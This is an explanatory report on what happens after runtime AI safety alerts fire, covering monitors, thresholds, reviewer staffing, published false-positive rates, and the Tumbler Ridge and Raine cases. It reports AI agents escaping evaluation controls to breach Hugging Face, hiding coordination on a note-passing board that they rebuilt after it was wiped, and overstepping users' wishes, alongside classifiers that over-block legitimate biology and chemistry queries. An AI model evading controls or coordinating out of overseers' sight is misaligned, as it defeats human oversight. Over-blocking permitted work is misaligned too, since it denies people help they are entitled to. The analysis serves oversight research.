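# What happens after a runtime AI safety alert fires

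## What is a runtime safety alert, and who receives it?

A runtime safety alert is a notice that an AI system may be doing harm, or helping someone do harm, while people are using it. Companies that run large language models, the software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, handle too many conversations for their staff to read, so they use monitors. A monitor is software, often a language model, that checks a running AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions for violations of the company's rules. When it marks a conversation or action, the mark is called a flag. A flag sent to a person or another system for a decision is an alert.

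An alert changes nothing by itself, so a person or a program has to decide whether it is correct, whether it matters and what to do about it.

### What a monitor reads

"Runtime" means the time during which a program is running. Companies also test their models before release, with prepared questions and tasks, to see how a model tends to behave, but these tests cannot show what a particular user will ask. Actual use is even harder to anticipate for AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands, edit files and browse the web for hours. An agent chooses each step as it goes, so there is no fixed plan to check beforehand, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends runtime monitoring over checks made before the agent starts.

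OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several tools for chatbot conversations, including blocklists, reasoning models and classifiers. A classifier is a small AI model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic built one to spot worrying questions about nuclear weapons and compares it to the system that labels spam in email.

Monitors of agents have more material to examine. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's monitors examine an agent's tool actions, whole sequences of its activity and its chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity instead of its text. The other three, in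 ascending order, are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

Many monitors produce a score, and the company picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more violations but also produces more false positives, which are flags on things that were not violations.

### What has gone wrong

Some alerts concern a user who seeks harmful help or plans violence. These users are hard to identify because people mention violence for many reasons, such as asking about the news, writing thrillers, studying history or venting. Anthropic's nuclear classifier faces a narrower version of this problem because it must distinguish weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy.

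Other alerts concern users in danger, usually from suicide or self-harm, who have typically broken no rule. On the Claude website, Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for possible suicidal thoughts and also flags fiction centred on suicide. Anthropic's written protocol also covers people who ask how to help someone else in distress. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, observes that chatbots detect, evaluate and respond to such risks in different and often opaque ways.

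Other alerts are about the AI agent itself. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking skill, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as actions that no human directed. The monitors that raise these alerts look for deception, cheating, sabotage, the copying out of private data and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI first used them mainly on its own staff's agents, then extended them with GPT-6 Astra to all customer traffic in which the model uses tools.

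The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Banning an account may stop a would-be attacker, but it would cut off a suicidal user from whatever help the chatbot was giving, and it does nothing about a model that will behave the same way for the next customer. Cases can also be hard to classify, because an agent that deletes a database may have acted on its own or followed the user's instructions. When Anthropic re-graded flagged sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, it therefore gave each one separate scores for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

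### Who gets the alert

The fastest receiver of an alert is software that automatically blocks the flagged response or action. OpenAI automatically blocks chatbot responses that its classifiers flag as unsafe. For agents, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each tool call before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

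Company reviewers work more slowly and see more context. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case by passing it up for closer study. An older document, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes a prioritised queue of human reviews, some to settle edge cases and some to audit the automated systems.

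On-call security staff take turns being reachable at any hour, and an urgent alert "pages" them, typically through their phones. Since the July break-in, OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to such a system. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also working on automatically terminating evaluations if nobody answers the page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that severe signals at the company, the victim of the break-in, now also page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

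The last receiver is the user. A permission prompt is a request that an agent's user approve an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts, but most of the actions are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic also had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so 13.6% may understate how often real developers would stop such a command.

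A user in danger instead receives a banner that, according to Anthropic, can offer crisis helplines or a short personal safety plan. The user is not asked to make a decision. Parents and the police sometimes learn of a case too, but only if the company decides to tell them.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at an AI company leaves an agent to repair a nightly report. The agent lacks permission to read one of the databases it needs. It finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to log in, and continues the repair.

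The first stage is detection. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and commands, scores them 0.86 against a threshold of 0.80, and raises a flag. There would have been no alert if the score had been 0.79 or if the monitor had not been running. The second failure happened at OpenAI, which had chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations from which its models broke out. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

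The next step is to gather context, such as whose password it was and whether the engineer had given permission earlier. If the record contains only the login command, the event looks like any other login and the alert goes no further. In an example from Anthropic, the same upload of code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination first.

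Triage is the first sorting of alerts into those to close, those to investigate and those to act on at once. The password alert joins a queue with everything else that came in overnight. It may sit there until morning, or a tired responder may close it because the last twenty like it were false, a failure usually called alert fatigue. An important alert can also be missed when alerts are sorted one at a time, because it may look trivial on its own. Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security signals, discovered the July intrusion by connecting several of them.

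An investigator then works out what happened and how far it went, including what the agent read and whether other agents have used the same password. An investigation can fail because each person knows only part of what happened. In late May 2026, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents were passing notes to each other. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

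Someone with enough authority then has to decide how to respond. An alert can pass every earlier stage and still go no further than this one, as happened at OpenAI on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff concluded that the evaluation did not need to stop. The decision looks worse in hindsight, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It is now specifying who may pause a run and who may approve a restart.

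Corrective action is a change someone makes in response to an alert. For the invented agent, that might mean stopping the run, cancelling the password and retraining the model to ask for access. For users, it often means a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of all kinds. Corrective action can be too narrow. After the July 5 incident, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to higher access and rebuilt the affected server. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had built another by July 8.

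The last stage is feedback to the people who maintain the monitor, who need to know whether the flag was right. If the responder closes a false alert without a note, the monitor will repeat the mistake. Appeals are one source of this feedback. Anthropic received 398,000 of them in those six months and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one appeal in ten. This is not the error rate for all bans, because there were only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans and the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical.

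Changing a classifier in response to feedback can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented misbehaviour, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On fresh attacks, the new version caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught.

Software that blocks immediately goes from detection to action with little context and no investigation. This is tolerable when a wrong block means the agent has to find another way to do its task, but much less tolerable when the action is a call to the police.

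### Correct alerts and useful ones

Four numbers describe how well a monitor detects. Imagine that one reads 1,000 conversations, of which 20 contain real violations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real violations, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are real violations, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. So although the monitor flags only one in twenty harmless cases, nearly three in four of its flags are false, and that share rises as violations become rarer.

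An alert is actionable if somebody needs to do something about it. Security teams have long treated this as separate from whether the alert is correct, since a correct alert may require no action. *CORTEX* (2025), a system of cooperating AI agents that sorts security alerts, first labels each alert actionable or non-actionable. Among the non-actionable alerts, it separates false positives from "benign positives", the security term for alerts that correctly detect suspicious activity that turns out to be legitimate.

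When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because their requests were full of real attack commands. The safeguards had correctly detected attack material, but the people sending it were defenders.

Whether an alert is actionable also depends on the action, since the same alert could easily justify showing a helpline banner but fall far short of justifying a call to the police. A banner does little harm to a novelist writing about a suicidal character, so Anthropic can reasonably flag fiction. OpenAI notifies the police only when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others.

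The test score that a company publishes for a monitor is normally a sensitivity or a false-positive rate, which describes only the first stage. In the table, the monitor caught 18 of 20 violations. If triage wrongly closes 6 of those 18, and the response to another 6 comes too late to help, the company has corrected only 6 of the 20 violations, but the monitor's sensitivity is still 90%. The score may not describe even the first stage very well in practice. Anthropic warns that its classifier's 7% miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks is not the miss rate on real traffic.

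## How many alerts are false, and how many reviewers do they need?

Serious violations on a popular chatbot are probably much rarer than the one in fifty in the table above, so the share of flags that are false is likely to be even higher. That share depends on only three numbers and can be calculated by hand.

### Why most flags are false

Write s for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate, and pick a conversation at random. The chance that it is a real violation and the monitor flags it is s·b. The chance that it is harmless and the monitor flags it anyway is f·(1 − b), because 1 − b is the share of conversations that are harmless. Dividing the chance of a correct flag by the chance of any flag gives the precision:

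precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The table's figures give (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), which is the same 27% as before.

The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. The paper's example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

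The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare what it tests for is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

Suppose a chatbot company's monitor reads 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is a real violation. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. Each day it flags 90 of the 100 real violations and 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, which is about 10,000. Precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 flags in 100 are false.

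The table shows what happens to this company if only the false-positive rate changes. It assumes that a person reads every flag, each review takes ten minutes and costs $10, and each reviewer reads flags for six hours a day.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Reviewers needed | Review cost per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% | 2,780 | $11,120 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 280 | $1,120 |
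| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% | 30 | $120 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% | 5 | $21 |

The false-positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity here. A perfect sensitivity of 100% would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate raises it to 8%. The lower rows are a little too kind, though, because companies usually cut false positives by raising the threshold, which also lowers sensitivity. (Companies can also pass the flags through a second filter, which has costs of its own.)

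An unflagged conversation is nearly always harmless, mainly because violations are rare to begin with. In the example, one in 100,000 conversations contains a violation before any monitoring. The monitor misses 10 violations among 9.99 million unflagged conversations, or about one in a million. A company could therefore report truthfully that 99.9999% of unflagged conversations were harmless, but the figure would be 99.999% even if the monitor never flagged anything.

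The base rate of 1 in 100,000 in the example is invented. Companies have trouble estimating the real rate, since they mostly learn about violations from the same monitors whose errors they want to measure. If violations were ten times as common, precision would be about 8% instead of 0.9%.

### How many reviewers

Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* points out that someone still has to review what an automated system flags. At ten minutes each, 10,090 alerts take about 1,680 hours to read. One reviewer can read 36 alerts in six hours, so the company needs about 280 reviewers.

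That means 280 reviewers on duty every day of the year. If each works five days a week, the company has to employ about 390, before it allows for holidays, sickness, training or managers. Ten minutes per alert is also an assumption. A short chat may take less, but an agent's session can run for hours, and a reviewer who has to work out whether the user authorised a particular command could easily need half an hour. At thirty minutes an alert, the company would need about 840 reviewers a day.

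### When a mostly false alert is worth reading

A review team may be worth its cost even if it spends 99% of its time on harmless conversations. At $10 a review, the company pays about $100,900 a day and finds 90 real violations, or about $1,120 per violation. That is worth spending to catch an attempt to make a weapon, but far too much to catch a spam account.

In general, an alert is worth reviewing when the probability that it is real, multiplied by the loss the review would avert, exceeds the cost of the review. If the probability is 0.9% and a review costs $10, reviewing a real alert must avert a loss of more than $1,120.

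The loss averted is usually smaller than the harm itself, because reviewers can misjudge a real alert or act too late. If they prevent the harm only one time in ten, it has to exceed $11,200 before the review pays for itself. Reading alerts is therefore worth much less at a company that rarely acts on them. False alerts can also reduce users' privacy, which the reviewers' wages don't account for. In the example, strangers read 10,000 private conversations a day in which nobody did anything wrong.

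The rule applies to each alert separately, and 0.9% is only the average chance that an alert is real. If the monitor gives scores, an alert that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be real than one near the top of the scale. If the chance at the threshold is 0.1%, reading an alert there is worth the cost only if catching a real one would avert a loss of more than $10,000. If there are too few reviewers to read everything, they should start with the alerts for which probability times loss is highest, so a 1% chance of a mass-casualty plot should come before a 50% chance of a fake account.

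In network security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. According to the paper, a company that acts on every signal ends up responding to a great many false alarms, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Waiting helps if more evidence arrives in the meantime. In the chatbot example, one flag multiplies the odds of a violation by s/f, or 900, raising them from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 110. A second flag later in the same conversation would raise them to about 8 to 1 in favour if the monitor's errors were independent. Often they won't be; for example, a novelist writing about a poisoning may set off the same monitor in every chapter.

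### Why alerts wait even when there are enough reviewers

The figure of 280 reviewers assumes that each always has exactly one alert to read. In practice, alerts arrive irregularly, so reviewers sometimes have nothing to do and sometimes fall behind.

If one reviewer can clear six alerts an hour and an average of λ arrive each hour, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(6 − λ) hours. This formula comes from the standard model in queueing theory, which assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently, that review times vary randomly around their ten-minute average, and that the reviewer takes alerts in order. The mean time is one hour at λ = 5 and three hours and twenty minutes at λ = 5.7, so a 14% increase in alerts more than triples it.

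The reason is that 6 − λ is the reviewer's spare capacity. The reviewer cannot work ahead during a quiet spell, so that time is lost, and only spare capacity can clear the backlog after a busy spell. At λ = 6 there is none, and the queue in the model grows without limit even though the reviewer can, on average, exactly keep up. The 280 reviewers are in the same position. Ten idle minutes in every hour keep the wait down to an hour, though a manager may see them as room for more work.

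This matters most for urgent alerts. In the model, the share of alerts that take longer than t hours is e^(−(6 − λ)t). At five alerts an hour (λ = 5), 61% would miss a 30-minute limit like the one OpenAI sets for its most severe alerts. At 5.7 an hour, 86% would miss it, and even at three an hour, when the reviewer is idle half the time, 22% would.

Letting urgent alerts jump the queue costs much less than paying reviewers to sit idle. Suppose that 5.7 alerts arrive an hour, that one every two hours is urgent, and that the reviewer stops other work to deal with it. Urgent alerts then take 11 minutes on average, and the average for the others rises only from 3 hours 20 minutes to about 3 hours 38. But an alert has to be recognised as urgent before anyone has read it, so a serious case with a low score waits with the others.

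Bursts of alerts also cause longer delays than the model predicts, because it treats alerts as arriving independently. An agent stuck in a loop may trip the same rule thirty times in a few minutes. A reviewer who already gets five alerts an hour can clear only one extra an hour, so thirty extra alerts take about thirty working hours.

Nights have a similar effect. If five alerts arrive an hour and nobody reads them between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., forty are waiting in the morning. Two reviewers who together clear twelve an hour will catch up at about 12:45 p.m., because five new alerts still arrive each hour. An alert that arrives just after 11 p.m. waits about eight hours for the day shift to start, and faster reviewers or more day staff would not shorten that wait.

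Large teams have an advantage because their reviewers can share a queue. Two reviewers with separate queues, each receiving five alerts an hour, finish an alert an average of one hour after it arrives. Sharing a single queue of ten alerts an hour cuts that average to 33 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. Much of that advantage disappears if only a few people can judge a biology question, read Korean or pause an important training run.

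### What companies have published

The 0.1% in the example is within the range of rates that AI companies report. Those rates are hard to compare because companies calculate them as shares of different things, such as messages, actions or whole sessions. Most of the rates are also for classifiers that block automatically, so a false positive denies the user an answer rather than taking up ten minutes of a reviewer's time.

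The most detailed figures concern Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a new version for a month in a "shadow deployment", where it judged real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting the answers. The new version would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version, released in 2025.

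The 0.05% is a share of all queries, including harmful ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* instead describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Nearly all queries are harmless, so the choice of denominator hardly changes the number. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The precision, meaning the share of refusals that were correct, could still be very low or very high, depending on how many users were actually seeking help with weapons. If 1 query in 100,000 were a real violation, at most 1 refusal in 50 could be correct.

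The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is 87%, but Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the drop is about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The final system's main advantages were that it was harder to attack and took much less compute to run.

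An average false-positive rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26% of those from GPQA, which has much harder science questions. The rate for all users is low partly because most of them never ask about chemistry. A working chemist might see a rate closer to 26%.

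For agents, alert rates are usually measured per tool call, a single action such as running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. Even a small rate adds up because agents make many calls. If 200 calls in a long session reach the classifier and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 55%. Anthropic makes the same point but says that a wrong block usually leads to only one retry. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, Anthropic found at least one block, right or wrong, in about 10% of sessions.

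The same classifier missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had done something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic calls this "the honest number", and it comes from real events rather than invented attacks. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

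When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, flag a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions. This figure again includes both correct and mistaken flags. Because it is a share of whole sessions, a session with ten fallbacks presumably counts the same as a session with one.

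Many of the false alerts resulted from a deliberate choice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay it by weeks or months. An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards.

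These changes are welcome for users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. But without a starting rate, we can't tell how many fallbacks an 85% cut removes. It could take them from 4% of sessions to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%. The 60% cut also comes partly from a change in the rules, since Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 could not. A flag on that work used to be correct and would now be a false positive, so the number of flags can fall even if the classifier gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

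Companies publish much less about the alerts that people have to read. OpenAI has published alert numbers for one monitor, which checks the work of coding agents used by its own staff. IT Brief UK reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (step-by-step records of what an agent did) and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is about seven a day, or little more than an hour's reading at ten minutes each. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced tens of thousands of alerts, so OpenAI must have set a far stricter standard for what reaches its reviewers. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, and without knowing how many, outsiders can't calculate its precision.

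The closest published figure to a precision comes from Claude Code sessions that Anthropic had flagged and then re-graded with a model. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live customer database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions that ran in auto mode and 6.3% of those in which users approved each action. A reviewer would have to read about 42 flagged auto-mode sessions, or 16 with user approval, to find one such case. Precision for all violations is probably higher, because sessions with milder harm may also have been flagged correctly. The sample includes only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

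None of Anthropic's posts on these classifiers gives a daily number of alerts or a number of reviewers. OpenAI named the teams that handled its 1,000 alerts but didn't say how large they were. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, looked at monitors that read agents' work after the fact. GovAI knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about such monitoring, and it concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either company's system worked. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but later filters may discard some of those flags before a person sees them. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything its employees had separately reported, which proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of invented attacks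 that reach a human reviewer, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

It also includes the question of what fraction of the models' output the monitors cover, and a gap at Anthropic shows why that matters. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the traffic at about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the blocking had also turned off the logging of flags, so this traffic produced no alerts, true or false, for eleven months.

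Anthropic later had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan the conversations it had kept. According to the blog *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), staff then read 62 conversations that the scan had marked as high-risk, excluding deliberate tests, and found that none gave an attacker usable help. Reading them would have taken one reviewer about ten hours. Finding no real case among the 62 is still consistent with a precision of up to about 5%, which would be several times better than in the worked example.

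## What happens when a user's conversation is flagged?

A company's rules for its reviewers limit what can happen after a user is flagged. OpenAI's rules treat a user who may hurt someone else very differently from one who may hurt themselves.

### What reviewers may do

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists reports from users and outsiders as sources of flags, in addition to monitors.

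When OpenAI detects a user who seems to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small specialised team of reviewers. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, it "may refer" the case to the police. The "imminent and credible" rule of April 2026 is worded more firmly and commits OpenAI to notifying the police.

Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Instead, ChatGPT is supposed to point the user to sources of help. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's. They can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them in the rare cases where its system and its reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In 2025 the company also said it was exploring a way for users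 to name an emergency contact.

At Anthropic, the listed penalties for breaking the rules are a warning, a suspension and the loss of access.

A reviewer can usually tell from the conversation whether a user broke the rules, which is enough for a ban. To decide on a police referral, the reviewer has to predict what a stranger will do, and much of the evidence, such as whether the person owns a gun, may never appear in the chat.

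### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and the company sent it to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the review and its outcome in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

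Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also attributes the flag and the ban to OpenAI itself. Most of what is known about the argument inside the company comes from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to the Journal, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI told the newspaper on the record that it had considered a referral, and that its criteria for one required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

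The victims' lawyers allege more than the Journal reported. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigations team judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police. The plaintiffs say the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, was involved in the original decision. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended calling the police.

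After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it did not catch her. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. She also injured about two dozen people.

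TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about her use of ChatGPT after the shooting. Canadian ministers met the company in Ottawa on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it had banned in June.

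O'Leary wrote that the work on the new criteria took place "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have changed its standard before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but reported no answer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, replied that the apology was necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

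By then the parents of a critically wounded girl had sued OpenAI, as The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). The families of seven victims sued in California in late April, and thirty people who were present at the shooting sued on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued later that month, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

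OpenAI first responded to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits by arguing that they belong in Canada. In dozens of motions, it argued that British Columbia's courts are better placed to judge questions about local police, mental-health treatment and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The company also tried to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, allowing only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

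Four days later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits on the merits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argued that it has no duty to warn like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As of early December 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

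### Where the response broke down

Detection worked in June 2025, when the monitor flagged the account eight months before the shooting. Triage seems to have worked too, since the case got past the first sorting. If the Journal's sources are right, about a dozen people discussed it, which is possible for very few alerts.

The clearest failure was the threshold for calling the police. OpenAI has conceded that under its newer criteria it would have referred the same case to them. The word "imminent" is a particular problem, because the attack came eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who knew in June that Van Rootselaar would attack a school the following February could have concluded that this was not imminent. OpenAI's April 2026 policy still uses the word, although reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a date.

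The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because many people write about gun violence and almost none of them go on to shoot anyone. A referral might also have changed nothing. The Journal reports that local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. But a referral could have told the police, who knew about the guns, about the chats OpenAI had found. As far as anyone has reported, nobody knew about both.

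Follow-up also failed. A ban stops the user's conversations on that account, but the company also loses its best source of information about the user. If the user comes back under another account, reviewers may not see the earlier history. The families who sued in April allege that OpenAI made this easy by giving users clear instructions for creating new accounts after a deactivation, according to CP24's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

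What happened on the second account is less clear. Van Rootselaar was evidently still using ChatGPT in autumn 2025, because OpenAI's motion describes her complaining about updates from that period. Some of the 1,800 refusals may therefore date from after the ban. When the model or a filter around it refuses a prompt, the user sees the refusal, but nobody else is alerted unless the company has arranged for that. The monitors may have flagged nothing on the second account, or they may have flagged something without the reviewers knowing whose account it was. OpenAI has said only that it did not know of the account until after the shooting.

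If OpenAI did adopt its new criteria before February 2026, it could also have reopened old cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account "if it were discovered today". OpenAI had already discovered that account, but her letter doesn't mention any re-examination of earlier bans. Rereading the accounts banned for violence in the previous year would probably have been much less work than reading the new flags, and it might have brought the June account to the police in time.

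### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a flag reached people who could act on it, but Matthew and Maria Raine allege that the flags about their son Adam never led to any intervention. Adam, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a California state court that August.

According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 scored above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. The Raines say OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted them.

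If these figures are right, a poorly chosen threshold can't explain the outcome, because even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 alerts about the same boy. The trend was also more informative than any single score, since a reader might reasonably take one dark message for a song lyric or the result of a bad day, but a tenfold rise over four months is much harder to dismiss. A monitor that scores each message separately would not detect that rise unless the company also added up each user's flags.

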